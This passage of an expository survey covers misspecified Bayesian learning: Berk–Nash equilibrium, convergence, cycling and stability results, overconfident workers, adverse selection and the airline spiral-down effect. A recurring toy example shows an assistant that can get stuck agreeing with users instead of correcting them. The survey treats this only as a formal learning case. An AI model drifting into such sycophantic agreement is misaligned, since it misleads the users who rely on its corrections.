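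If she always chooses effort a, her best-fitting estimate of the return is (1 + a)/(2 + a), because a low return explains why her output is lower than she expected. This estimate is 0.5 at no effort and 0.667 at maximum effort, and mixtures of efforts give values in between, so efforts outside that range can't last. If she chooses only efforts between 0.5 and 0.667, her estimates must lie between 0.6 and 0.625, and the next round narrows the range to about 0.615 to 0.619. The ranges shrink to a single effort of about 0.618, so her effort converges to that value whatever her prior, as long as the prior doesn't exclude any return in the relevant range. With a correct view of her ability, she would have chosen 1.

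In other problems, the guarantee is true but uninformative. When users are hard to please, the assistant keeps switching between agreeing and correcting, and both actions survive deletion. Both also survive when users are easily pleased, even though the assistant may then settle on either one. Rationalizability limits which actions the learner can keep taking, but not how often it takes them.

Berk-Nash rationalizability takes its name partly from rationalizability in game theory, which deletes actions that are not a best response to anything the other players might reasonably do. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* shows that when players' models are correct, the new concept gives the same answer as a version of the old one in two-player games. With more players, it can rule out more actions than the old one.

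### Wrong models as causal graphs

In 2016, the economist Ran Spiegler proposed a related concept, *personal equilibrium*, in which a graph represents the learner's model class. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a supposed cause to its effect. A missing or reversed arrow can make the learner assume two variables are independent when they aren't.

To compute the best-fitting model for a given graph, we take the true frequency of each variable given its supposed causes and multiply these frequencies together. The buyer's graph, for instance, has no arrow between the seller's price and the object's value. He learns the distribution of each and multiplies them, which loses the link between price and value. Both distributions are correct, so the error comes entirely from how he combines them.

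Esponda and Pouzo describe personal equilibrium as a special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium for a single learner, one that doesn't explain how the learner reaches it. It suits mistakes about causes and correlations, but not mistakes about the form of a relationship, such as the taxpayer's belief that a rising marginal rate is constant. Spiegler has the learner deviate from its chosen action with a tiny probability. Without these "trembles", the learner would have no data on actions it never takes, and some of the frequencies the graph requires would be undefined.

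### Several learners

When there are several players, each has its own model class and observes its own consequences, which depend on everyone's actions. Their strategies form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is optimal under some belief that gives probability only to the models in that player's class that best fit the data generated by all the strategies together. Each player is therefore trying to learn a process that includes the other players' behaviour and changes when that behaviour changes.

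A model that looks wrong can be correct for a particular pattern of behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo consider a government that believes higher inflation reduces unemployment, when in fact only unexpected inflation does. If the public's forecast stays fixed, each extra point of inflation is also an extra point of unexpected inflation, so the model fits perfectly once the government has learned the right intercept and slope.

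Suppose, for illustration, that unemployment averages 5% when inflation is fully expected, each percentage point of surprise inflation lowers it by half a point, and the government minimises the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. In equilibrium, inflation is 2.5%, the public expects it, and unemployment stays at 5%. A government that understood the role of surprise, but still took the public's forecast as given, would choose the same policy. The economist Thomas Sargent had already found this equivalence for a government that learns by ordinary regression.

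The multi-player theory also makes the simplifying assumption that each player learns as if the others were drawing their actions from an unchanging distribution. The players' view is generally wrong while everyone is learning, but it becomes accurate if behaviour settles. Esponda and Pouzo point out that a player who understood how the others learn might try to manipulate them. A theory of such players would need to specify what each believes about the others' models, what they believe about those beliefs, and so on. The simplification is more natural in a large population, where no single player can much influence what the others learn.

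### Actions with lasting effects

Many decisions also change the situation in which the learner makes its next one. Someone who saves more today has more income to divide tomorrow, for example. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the concept to such problems. A policy now specifies an action for each state s, and the learner's models predict the next state. In place of action shares, they use m(s, a), the long-run share of rounds in which the learner is in state s and takes action a. The average misfit becomes

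Σ m(s, a) · KL( P(· | s, a) ‖ M_θ(· | s, a) ),

where the sum runs over states and actions. In equilibrium, the policy is optimal under the best-fitting belief, and the shares are those that the policy produces in the real world. Behaviour now affects the fit through the states it leads to, as well as through the actions themselves.

In one of their examples, a worker doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are hard to find. Her searches therefore fall disproportionately in bad times, but she takes them as evidence about job-hunting in general. She becomes too pessimistic and accepts wages that are too low. In another, an investor wrongly believes that what makes her want to invest is unrelated to productivity. If she in fact invests more when productivity is low, she underestimates productivity and invests too little.

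Lasting states also make patience harder to model. The equilibrium definition treats the learner's belief as fixed, but a patient learner accounts for its future learning and may choose differently as a result. When only beliefs carry over between rounds, the learner never expects extra information to hurt it. Esponda and Pouzo show that when actions also change the state, the value of experimenting can be negative. An action may then look best to a learner that ignores future changes in its belief but not to one that anticipates them.

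Their equilibrium describes the steady states of sufficiently impatient learners. For patient ones, they add a condition called *exhaustive learning*, under which the learner sees nothing left to learn in the steady state. That condition still allows false beliefs about untried actions, so they also define *perfect Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a stricter version that is robust to experimentation.

### The choice of model class

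All these concepts take the model class as given. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes this as a gap in the literature, since most papers assume a particular misspecification without examining when we should expect it to take hold among rational people.

Esponda and Pouzo defend the approach by comparing it with assuming a false belief directly. Their example is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a performance and then watches the next one. The two performances are independent and her comments have no effect, but she ignores regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Students she criticises after a poor performance usually improve, and those she praises usually get worse, so she concludes that criticism works and praise does harm.

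We could simply assume that she believes this, but then we wouldn't know how her belief would change if she behaved differently. We can work that out from the model class. If performances are normally distributed and she criticises only those below average, criticism will seem to raise the next performance by 0.80 standard deviations and praise will seem to lower it by the same amount. If she criticises everything up to one standard deviation above average, the apparent benefit of criticism falls to 0.29 and the apparent harm of praise rises to 1.53. If we measured her belief under one habit and treated it as fixed, our predictions under the other would be wrong.

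This is a good argument for deriving beliefs from a model class, but we still need a way to choose the class, and the choice can determine the result. An assistant that assumes its two approval rates add up to 1 can get stuck agreeing with users, while one that assumes they add up to 1.5 may learn to correct the same users. Without separate evidence for the class, an economist could therefore pick one that explains either behaviour after the fact.

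In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo accept part of the objection. They consider a fixed class natural when the learner doesn't recognise its own bias. But many people know that their models are approximations, and the theory assumes that its learners never consider that their own models might be.

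## Whether learning settles, cycles or drifts

Esponda and Pouzo prove in two steps that a learner's actions can converge only to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. First, once the learner takes the same action in nearly every round, nearly all its data come from that action, so a version of Berk's theorem applies and its belief concentrates on the models that best fit those data. Second, the learner keeps choosing the action, so the action must look best under some belief concentrated on those models. An action that meets both conditions is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

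The proof assumes that actions converge, but they often don't. The learner may switch between actions forever, with or without stable long-run proportions. Its belief may also drift away from the truth in a way that can't be detected from the equilibrium conditions.

### A seller who cannot keep to one price

Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand may never stop changing its price. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the seller charges 2 or 10 in each round. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 units at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20, so it should always charge 2.

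The seller believes average sales lie on a straight line, α − β × price, with an intercept α between 33 and 40 and a slope β between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true averages has α = 42 and β = 4, both outside the seller's ranges. The seller also believes sales vary around the line with normal noise of a fixed variance, so the best-fitting line is the one with the smallest squared error, averaged over the prices the seller has charged.

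If the seller always charges 2, the only line in its class that predicts the 34 sales it sees has α = 40 and β = 3. That line predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises its price. If it always charges 10, the lines that correctly predict 2 sales have slopes between 3.1 and 3.5. They all predict at least 26.8 sales at a price of 2, for a revenue of at least about 54 instead of 20, so the seller lowers its price. Neither price is an equilibrium, so the price can't converge.

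The only equilibrium mixes the two prices, which means that they must look equally profitable:

2(α − 2β) = 10(α − 10β), or α = 12β.

When the seller rarely charges 10, the best-fitting intercept is 40, the highest it can consider, so the slope has to be 10/3. This line predicts 33.3 sales at a price of 2, two thirds of a unit too few, and 6.7 at a price of 10, about 4.7 too many. A steeper line would reduce the error at the high price and increase the error at the low one. The error at the high price is seven times as large, and a change in slope moves the prediction there five times as far. One round at 10 therefore affects the fitted slope as much as 35 rounds at 2, in the opposite direction, and the effects balance when the seller charges 10 in one round out of 36.

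This balance also makes the seller's revenue forecast correct on average. The seller expects 66.7 per round at either price. It earns 68 in 35 rounds out of 36 and 20 in the other, which also averages 66.7. Comparing total revenue with the forecast would therefore not reveal that the seller is wrong about sales at both prices. Nyarko found that a correctly specified seller settles on the best price.

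### Tracking the shares of actions

The seller never settles on a price, but the share of rounds in which it charges 10 converges to 1/36. The proof uses a method by Esponda and colleagues that tracks the shares of past actions rather than the latest action or belief. Late in the process, these shares almost determine the learner's belief and therefore its next action, which changes the shares slightly.

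In words, the shares always move towards an action that looks best under the models that best fit the data so far. In symbols,

dσ/ds ∈ B(σ) − σ,

where B(σ) contains every mixture of actions that are each optimal under some best-fitting belief for the shares σ. The symbol ∈ appears instead of an equals sign because a learner that finds two actions equally good could take either, so the shares could move in more than one direction. Mathematicians call such a relation a *differential inclusion*. The variable s is a slow clock that advances roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because each new round changes the shares less than the one before. The points where the shares can stay still are the generalised Berk–Nash equilibria.

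The share of rounds in which the seller charges 10 rises when it is below 1/36 and falls when it is above. Ignoring random noise, if the seller charged 10 in its first 100 rounds, it would then have to charge 2 until about round 3,600 to bring the share down to 1/36. If it charged 2 in those first rounds instead, three rounds at 10 would be enough to raise the share above 1/36.

The inclusion approximates the real process well only over a limited stretch of the slow clock, so the real shares might not stay near an equilibrium even if it attracts the inclusion's solutions. Esponda and Pouzo rule this out by showing that, from every starting point, the solutions come close to 1/36 within a common time limit and stay there. This lets them join one stretch to the next and conclude that the share converges to 1/36 with probability one. By the same argument, the assistant whose users are hard to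 please agrees in one third of rounds in the long run.

### Shares that never settle

The shares themselves can also cycle forever. Esponda and colleagues give an example with three actions, each with a different typical outcome. The learner believes that its actions don't affect the outcome, so its best-fitting model reflects how often it has taken each action. Whenever it has mostly taken one action, the resulting data make another look best, so it keeps cycling through the three.

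In a constructed version, actions 1, 2 and 3 always produce outcomes 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The numbers form a circle, so 1 follows 3. The learner thinks that an action earns one point if the outcome is the number before its own, loses two points if it is the number after, and otherwise earns nothing. Outcome 1 therefore makes action 2 look attractive, outcome 2 favours action 3, and outcome 3 favours action 1. One possible history follows.

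| After round | Share of action 1 | Share of action 2 | Share of action 3 | Action taken until the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 3 |
| 1,400 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1 |
| 2,800 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 2 |
| 5,600 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 3 |

Each run of one action lasts as long as the whole history before it, so the shares of the actions never settle. This problem has an equilibrium in which the learner takes each action a third of the time, but any small departure from it grows. Esponda and colleagues call such an equilibrium *repelling* and prove that the shares converge to it with probability zero. The proof needs a separate argument because the inclusion always has a solution that starts at the equilibrium and stays there.

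Cycles of this kind need a model class with more than one dimension, because a single parameter on an interval can only move up or down. Esponda and colleagues prove that in this one-parameter case the best fit converges with probability one, as long as every mixture of actions has a unique best fit and only finitely many parameter values can occur in equilibrium. This result covers the assistant with the single parameter t if its class leaves out the extreme values 0 and 1. With easily pleased users, its estimate settles at 0.2 or 0.7, because the equilibrium at 0.5 is repelling.

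The reduction to one parameter also makes the method easier to use. With many actions and several parameters, the inclusion can be very hard to solve.

### Habits that survive bad luck

Some equilibria hold the learner once it gets close. An action is a *uniformly strict Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it is the only optimal action under every belief that puts weight only on the models that best fit the data the action generates. Always agreeing with easily pleased users qualifies, because the only best-fitting model is t = 0.7, and agreeing is strictly better under that model.

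Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove that uniform strictness is equivalent to a form of stability. Suppose we want the learner to settle on the action with a probability of at least 99%, or any other figure short of certainty. If the action is uniformly strict, this will happen whenever the learner starts with enough of its belief on models that predict the action's results almost as the best-fitting ones do. The argument has three parts:

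1. Near those beliefs, the action beats every alternative by some margin. A patient learner might also value an alternative for the information it brings, but when belief is concentrated enough, this value is smaller than the margin.
2. While the learner takes the action, the data tend to favour the models that support it.
3. A run of unusual data could still push belief away, but the more concentrated the belief is at the start, the less likely this becomes.

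If an action isn't uniformly strict, another action is at least as good under some model that best fits the data the first action produces. A learner that starts out certain of that model can take the other action forever.

The difference matters even when there is only one equilibrium. In an example by Fudenberg and colleagues, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. The only equilibrium is a price of 5, at which half the customers buy. The low range predicts that three eighths will buy and the high range predicts five eighths, so the two fit equally well. The best price is 5 under the high range but 4 under the low range.

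At a price of 5, each sale multiplies the odds on the high range by 5/3, and each refusal divides them by the same factor. The odds therefore wander without drift, like those of the learner with two permitted coins, and eventually they favour the low range. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the price never converges, even though the equilibrium is unique and 5 is strictly best under one of the tied models.

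A seller that cares only about current revenue would charge 5 when it considers the high range more likely and 4 when it considers the low range more likely. At 4, three quarters of customers buy, as the high range predicts, while the low range predicts only half, so the seller soon sees enough evidence for the high range to return to 5. Its visits to 4 are short on average, but its stretches at 5 have an infinite average length. The share of rounds at 4 therefore shrinks to zero, and the shares alone would wrongly suggest that the seller has settled at 5, even though it returns to 4 infinitely often.

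The stability theorem applies when there are finitely many actions and outcomes. It doesn't give the chance that a learner's belief will ever come close enough to an equilibrium for the theorem to take effect.

### Starting beliefs and luck

That chance depends partly on luck. In another example by Fudenberg and colleagues, a seller chooses an output of 1 or 2, and then a competitor, newly drawn each round, does the same. The competitor chooses the higher output two thirds of the time if the seller chose 1, and one third of the time if the seller chose 2. But the seller believes competitors choose without seeing its output.

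The seller's profit is its own output multiplied by the difference between 4.5 and the two firms' total output. It therefore prefers an output of 1 when it thinks the competitor will choose 2 more than half the time. If it produces 1, it sees competitors produce 2 most of the time and concludes that producing 2 would earn it less. It earns about 1.83 per round, when it could earn 2.33 by producing 2. If it does produce 2, its competitors mostly produce 1, which supports that choice as well.

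Both outputs are uniformly strict equilibria. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if a learner thinks its actions have no effect on outcomes, every uniformly strict equilibrium has some chance of becoming its permanent choice. This holds for any starting belief that doesn't exclude part of the model class.

In this example, we can calculate how the chance of settling on each output depends on the start. Suppose that the seller initially considers every probability equally likely and produces 2 when it is undecided. Its choice then depends only on whether competitors have so far chosen 2 more often than 1. Once either count is ahead by one, the seller's response tends to increase the lead, and there is an even chance that the counts never become equal again. The seller has a two in three chance of settling on the better output and a one in three chance of settling on the worse one.

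Now suppose it starts with a belief equivalent to having already seen five more high outputs than low ones. The counts have a one in 32 chance of ever evening out, so its chance of settling on the better output falls to about 2%. Two sellers with the same starting belief can still settle on different outputs if their first few observations differ.

In other cases, luck can't correct a wrong belief. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a central bank that chooses whether to peg its currency to the dollar. The peg makes a boom more likely but exposes the currency to speculative attack. The true chance of an attack under the peg is 10%, while the bank thinks it is either 10% or 90%. By the bank's own measure of success, pegging is actually worth more than twice as much as floating. If the bank starts out confident enough in the 90% figure, it floats the currency and learns nothing about attacks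 under a peg, so it never changes its mind. A more patient bank would need a stronger initial conviction to behave this way.

Pegging is nevertheless a uniformly strict equilibrium, and a bank that started near the right belief would very probably keep the peg. The output-choosing seller's starting belief changes how likely each outcome is, but the bank's can determine the outcome, because a bank that floats gets no evidence that could correct its belief.

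### Small errors when learning slows down

The martingale argument for following beliefs directly fails when the learner is misspecified. In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021) recover part of the argument by tracking a different quantity.

In the earlier fair-coin example, the learner considers 0.3 and 0.6 as possible chances of heads. Since 0.6 fits better, the odds of 0.3 against 0.6 almost certainly shrink to zero over time. Yet the expected odds grow by 12.5% with each toss, because a head halves the odds and a tail multiplies them by 1.75, for an average factor of 1.125. The expected odds grow because rare runs of tails make the odds large enough to dominate the average.

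Taking the fourth root of the odds gives these runs less weight and lowers the average factor to about 0.996. The fourth root is therefore a *supermartingale*, a quantity that never rises in expectation. Nonnegative supermartingales converge and are unlikely to grow far beyond their starting value. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, their fourth root is 0.1, so the chance that the odds ever become even is at most 10%.

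Frick and colleagues say that model θ *q-dominates* model θ′ under an action a if, for a power q above zero,

Σ P(y | a) · [ M_θ′(y | a) / M_θ(y | a) ]^q ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the outcomes y. If θ has the smaller KL divergence under a, this holds for some small enough q. If θ strictly q-dominates every other model at all beliefs close to certainty in θ, then a learner that starts close enough to θ will very probably become certain of it. The condition doesn't have to hold at certainty itself, which matters when a learner stops gathering evidence as it becomes sure.

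Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a person who doesn't know whether her ability is low or high. In each round she chooses how much effort to put into getting feedback, then receives good or bad news. The chance of good news is effort × ability plus a base rate, and she slightly underestimates the base rate. Getting feedback is a burden, so she makes some effort while she is uncertain and none once she is sure.

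When she makes no effort, both ability levels predict the same news, so certainty of either one is a Berk–Nash equilibrium belief. We can't use KL divergence at those beliefs to determine which will last, so we have to look at what happens when she is nearly certain. In the made-up example below, ability is either 0.4 or 0.6, and her true ability is 0.4. The base rate is 0.21, but she thinks it is 0.20.

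| Effort | True chance of good news | Prediction if ability is low | Prediction if ability is high | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.500 | Low |
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.220 | 0.230 | High |
| 0.01 | 0.214 | 0.204 | 0.206 | High |

When she makes serious effort, the news correctly points to low ability. As she becomes confident that her ability is low, she makes less effort, and the news depends more on the base rate. She then receives slightly more good news than she expects, which high ability explains better, so her belief moves away from the truth. When she is nearly certain that her ability is high, she also makes little effort, but the same extra good news supports her belief.

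Certainty of high ability is therefore stable, and certainty of low ability is unstable, regardless of the learner's true ability. Frick and colleagues extend the example to more than two levels of ability and show that her belief converges to the highest level whatever her true level. With the right base rate, she would have learned her true ability.

The error can be as small as we like. In the example, high ability fits better when effort is below about 0.1. If she underestimated the base rate by only 0.001, this threshold would fall to about 0.01, but her effort would still drop below it as she approached certainty. She would have to become more confident of the truth first, so she might hold roughly the right belief for a very long time. The theorem describes where her belief ends up, but a real learner might stop before it gets there.

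Frick and colleagues find a similar effect when people learn from each other's choices. Suppose consumers judge a new product's safety partly by whether earlier consumers bought it, and slightly underestimate how willing others are to take risks. As buyers rely more on earlier purchases, their own purchases reveal less about what they privately know. The consumers eventually become confident that the product has the highest possible safety level, whatever its actual safety. Bohren and Hauser showed in 2021 that a small enough misspecification doesn't prevent successful learning in settings where learning doesn't slow down in this way.

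A global version of the martingale method repeatedly eliminates models that others dominate, much as Berk–Nash rationalizability eliminates actions. Unlike the stability theorem, it can handle a continuum of actions. But most of its results assume finitely many parameter values, and actions must change continuously with belief, at least near certainty. It therefore works well for modeling someone who gradually reduces her effort, and less well for a seller who jumps between two prices.

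### Learners that keep experimenting

A forward-looking learner may accept a lower payoff now for information it can use later. Esponda and Pouzo show that if its action shares converge, they still converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, provided the best-fitting models make the same predictions about the actions in use. The learner then expects no further information from those actions, so caring about later payoffs gives it no reason to choose differently.

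But patience can prevent the shares from converging, or keep actions changing that would otherwise settle. *Active Learning with a Misspecified Prior*, by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), studies a learner that updates between two wrong models in continuous time. It shows that a forward-looking learner may keep seeing a benefit in experimenting, so its actions never converge where those of a learner that cared only about the present would.

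A constructed example with the fair coin shows how this can happen. The learner believes the chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. In each round it can bet on heads or tails, or take a safe payment of 0.6 without seeing the toss. A correct bet pays 1.

A learner that starts with equal weights on the two models expects either bet to pay 0.5. If it cares only about the current round, it therefore takes the safe payment, sees no tosses, and never changes its behaviour. If it started out more confident in one model, it would bet for a while, but the tosses would eventually bring its belief back to the middle, and it would then switch to the safe payment for good.

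A patient learner expects a few tosses to reveal which way the coin is biased, after which it could win three bets out of four. If it values each round's payoff at 90% of the previous round's, the prospect of those wins is enough to make it bet even when it is undecided. But the coin is fair, so the tosses never reveal a bias, and whenever the evidence evens out, the learner keeps betting for the same reason. It switches between heads and tails forever and earns 0.5 per round on average, while the impatient learner earns 0.6.

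## Whether the loop enlarges or reduces the error

A learner that settles on a wrong belief might have been just as wrong if it had never acted on what it learned. To isolate the effect of the loop, we can compare two learners with the same model class, one that fits its model to data from a single fixed action and one that changes its action after every fit. Depending on the problem, the learner that changes its action can end up further from the truth or closer to it.

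### An overconfident worker

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) makes this comparison for people who are certain of an inflated view of their own ability and have to learn about something else, such as the return to effort. The worker described earlier, who overrates her ability, follows one of the paper's models. Her ability is 1 and she is certain that it is 2, so with effort a she produces (1 + a)r on average but expects (2 + a)r. The true return r is 1, and her best effort equals her estimate of r.

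Suppose she starts with the ideal effort, a = 1. Her output averages 2. Under her model, this output comes from three units of input, so she estimates that r is 2/3. If a supervisor held her effort at 1, she would never revise this estimate, but her effort would still be ideal. If she acts on the estimate, she cuts her effort to 0.667 and her average output falls to 1.667. She divides this by 2.667 units of input and gets a new estimate of 0.625. Further rounds bring her to the resting point of 0.618 found earlier.

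Lower effort makes her next estimate of the return worse because she imagines a unit of ability she doesn't have. At an effort of 1, that unit is one of the three units of input she thinks she supplies, so her estimate is a third too low. When she cuts her effort, the imaginary unit becomes a larger share of the total, and she has to assume an even lower return to explain her output.

A second worker has the same true ability but believes it is only 0.5. At an effort of 1 her output also averages 2, but she thinks she supplied 1.5 units of input and concludes that r is 1.333. Her first estimate is off by the same amount as the first worker's, but in the other direction. The table shows what happens as each worker refits to data from her latest effort. The payoff is true average output minus the cost of effort, a²/2, and it equals 1.5 at the ideal effort.

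| Fit | Believes ability is 2: estimate of r | Payoff from acting on it | Believes ability is 0.5: estimate of r | Payoff from acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.667 | 1.444 | 1.333 | 1.444 |
| Second | 0.625 | 1.430 | 1.273 | 1.463 |
| Third | 0.619 | 1.427 | 1.282 | 1.460 |
| Limit | 0.618 | 1.427 | 1.281 | 1.461 |

More effort makes the mistake about ability matter less for both workers. The overconfident worker's error grows because she responds to her first estimate by working less, while the underconfident worker's error shrinks because she works more. Even so, most of the overconfident worker's loss comes from acting on her first estimate, which accounts for 0.056 per round, while all the later refitting adds only 0.017.

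### Testing the direction of the feedback

In general, the loop enlarges an error if the resulting action produces data that push the fit further in the same direction, and reduces it if the data push the fit back.

We can also estimate by how much. Suppose that when the learner's belief shifts by one unit, the resulting change in its action shifts the next best fit by g units. If the first fit is wrong by e, and g is constant and lies between −1 and 1, repeated refitting brings the total error to

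e + ge + g²e + … = e / (1 − g).

For the overconfident worker, g is about 0.13, which raises an error of 0.333 to 0.382. For the underconfident worker, g is about −0.19, which lowers the error to 0.281. If g is above one, as it is near the mixed equilibrium for the assistant with easily pleased users, a small error keeps growing until the learner reaches another resting point or the limit of its model class.

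The result also depends on the fixed action we use for comparison. If the overconfident worker had begun with no effort, her first estimate would have been 0.5, and acting on it would have raised her effort towards 0.618. Heidhues and colleagues therefore limit their proof that learning is self-defeating to learners whose fixed action is at or above the ideal, or not too far below it. They also assume that the best action rises with the thing being learned but not with ability. If the best action rises with ability, an overconfident person starts out doing too much, and the first downward revision may help.

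Sometimes the error cancels completely. Suppose a team's output depends on its members' total ability and on how hard one member works. If she overrates herself, she will underrate her teammates by exactly enough to get the total right, and will choose the right effort. Heidhues and colleagues show that learning reliably leads to the best action only in problems like this one, where ability and the unknown quantity affect output only through some combination of the two. Statisticians usually consider it a problem when data can't separate two quantities, but here it lets the learner choose the best action despite her false beliefs.

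### When mistakes are costly

An overconfident person learns worse when a wrong action reduces output more, though we might expect the opposite. In another of Heidhues and colleagues' models, output equals a person's ability plus the state of the world, minus a penalty for any mismatch between the action and the state. One of their examples is a policymaker who has to match drug policy to underlying conditions.

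In a constructed version, the policymaker overrates his ability by 1, and each unit of mismatch between his action and the state lowers output by k. If he underestimates the state by x, his action is wrong by x and output falls by kx. He has to explain a total shortfall of 1 + kx, so his belief settles where x = 1 + kx, or x = 1/(1 − k). If he instead underrates his ability by 1, the lost output offsets some of his unexpected success, and the error is 1/(1 + k).

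| Penalty per unit of mismatch | Overrates ability: error about the state | Output lost | Underrates ability: error about the state | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Raising the penalty makes the overconfident policymaker's belief much worse, because he takes the damage he does as further evidence of bad conditions. Heidhues and colleagues prove that his loss can be any multiple of his overconfidence, while an underconfident person's loss in this model is always smaller than their underconfidence.

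Overconfidence can make people give up too easily. Once the worker who thinks her ability is 2 has finished learning, she correctly expects a payoff of 1.427. She would take another job that offered 1.45, although she could earn 1.5 by staying and working harder. She would have expected 2.5 at the start if she had the right idea of the return to effort.

Laboratory evidence supports the main prediction. Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, found that overconfident participants repeatedly chose poor actions, misread the results, and became increasingly mistaken about the state they were trying to learn. Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, gave people incorrectly marked tests and tracked their beliefs about the marker's accuracy. They found no effect in underconfident participants. The theory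 predicts a limited error for such people rather than none, so this result fits it only loosely.

### A buyer who ignores selection

In the earlier example, the buyer who ignores selection could choose from only three prices, and he offered the same one whether he saw every object or only those he bought. If he can offer any price, which objects he sees can determine whether he offers too much or too little.

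In a constructed version, an object's value to its seller is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the object is worth 0.3 more to the buyer. If the buyer offers p, only sellers who value their objects at p or less accept, so the objects he gets are worth p/2 + 0.3 to him on average. His true average profit per offer is p(0.3 − p/2), which is highest when p is 0.3.

A buyer who ignores selection and thinks the average object is worth v to him expects a profit of p(v − p) from offering p, so he offers v/2.

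- **He learns from the whole population.** The average object is worth 0.8 to him, so he offers 0.4.
- **He learns from his own purchases.** If he starts at the best price of 0.3, the objects he buys are worth 0.45 on average, so he lowers his offer to 0.225. Sellers with better objects now refuse, the average falls again, and he cuts his offer to 0.206. He ends at 0.2.

When the buyer offers less, he gets worse objects and concludes that he should offer even less. Here g is 1/4, so an initial error of 0.075 in the price grows to 0.1. The buyer who learns from the whole population makes an equally large error in the opposite direction, and both buyers earn 0.04 per round when they could earn 0.045.

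The tie is a coincidence of these numbers. If the object were worth only 0.1 more to the buyer than to the seller, the best price would be 0.1. The buyer who learned from his own purchases would offer 0.067 and earn 0.0044 per round, close to the maximum of 0.005, even though refitting on his own data would still lower his price. The population-trained buyer would offer 0.3 and lose 0.015 per round, because his representative sample includes objects that no seller would part with at that price.

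With the original margin of 0.3, the two buyers also have opposite effects on how often trade occurs. At the best price, 30% of offers lead to a sale. The population-trained buyer raises this to 40%, while the buyer who learns from his purchases lowers it to 20%. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, assumed that players correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information, as the population-trained buyer does. Esponda (2008), in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*, required naive players' beliefs about quality and about others' behaviour to be jointly consistent in equilibrium. He found that ignoring selection makes adverse selection worse, contrary to the earlier literature.

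People seem to make this kind of mistake. In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) ran an experiment in which participants' own choices produced biased data. Participants had all the information they needed to correct for the bias if they understood it, but almost none did so optimally.

### Airline seats that spiral down

Airlines hold back some seats for late customers who will pay a high fare, and call the number of these seats the *protection level*. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies how the protection level can fall over time when a manager is wrong about how customers choose.

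The problem comes from flexible customers, who would pay the high fare but take a low-fare ticket if they can get one. A manager who ignores them treats high-fare demand as fixed and estimates it from past high-fare sales. When the airline offers more low-fare tickets, flexible customers buy those instead, high-fare sales fall, and the manager concludes that fewer people want high-fare tickets. The airline then reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers and offers even more low-fare tickets.

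In an earlier paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give an example in which a plane has 100 seats and tickets cost 1 or 0.7. On average, 50 customers who will only buy low-fare tickets arrive first, then 50 flexible customers, then 50 who will only buy high-fare tickets. The manager instead believes that about 75 low-fare customers arrive, followed by 75 high-fare customers. The manager chooses the protection level by a standard rule, protecting another seat as long as the high fare times the chance of selling that seat exceeds the low fare. With these fares, high-fare demand should exceed the protection level on about 70% of flights.

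The best protection level is 95. The manager's original model recommends 70, which is too low but not disastrous. But if the manager starts at 100 and adjusts the level after each flight using high-fare sales, it falls to the worst possible value, which we calculate from the arrival rates to be zero. Using the same rates, we estimate that revenue averages about 96 per flight at the best level, 91 at a level of 70, and 71 when the airline protects no seats. The wrong model costs the airline about 6% of its revenue if the manager never refits it, and about 26% if the manager keeps refitting it.

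In this example, the first half of the fall in the protection level happens because the airline almost never sells more high-fare tickets than the number of seats it protects. The manager wants demand to exceed the protection level on 70% of flights, sees that sales hardly ever do, and lowers the level, which then caps sales at a lower number. Flexible customers can't explain this part of the fall, because as long as the airline protects more than about 50 seats, the customers who arrive first buy all the low-fare tickets and the flexible ones pay the high fare.

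The manager would do much better by also counting the customers who ask for a high-fare ticket after the plane is full. At any protection level above about 50, this count would average 100, and the rule would choose 95, the best level. The manager would still wrongly believe that demand doesn't depend on the protection level, but in this case refitting would correct the decision. Kleywegt and colleagues show that this count can still depend on the protection level, since flexible customers who have already bought low-fare tickets aren't counted.

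### A government that discovers the wrong trade-off

The government in Sargent's model believes that inflation reduces unemployment, when only unexpected inflation does. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) studies a version in which unemployment averages 5% and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. The government minimises the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. It sets an inflation target, but random disturbances push actual inflation slightly above or below it. The public knows the target and expects inflation to equal it.

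Suppose the government starts with a target of zero and refits only to data from its latest target. When a disturbance raises inflation by a point, unemployment falls by a point, so the government fits the line

unemployment = 5 − inflation.

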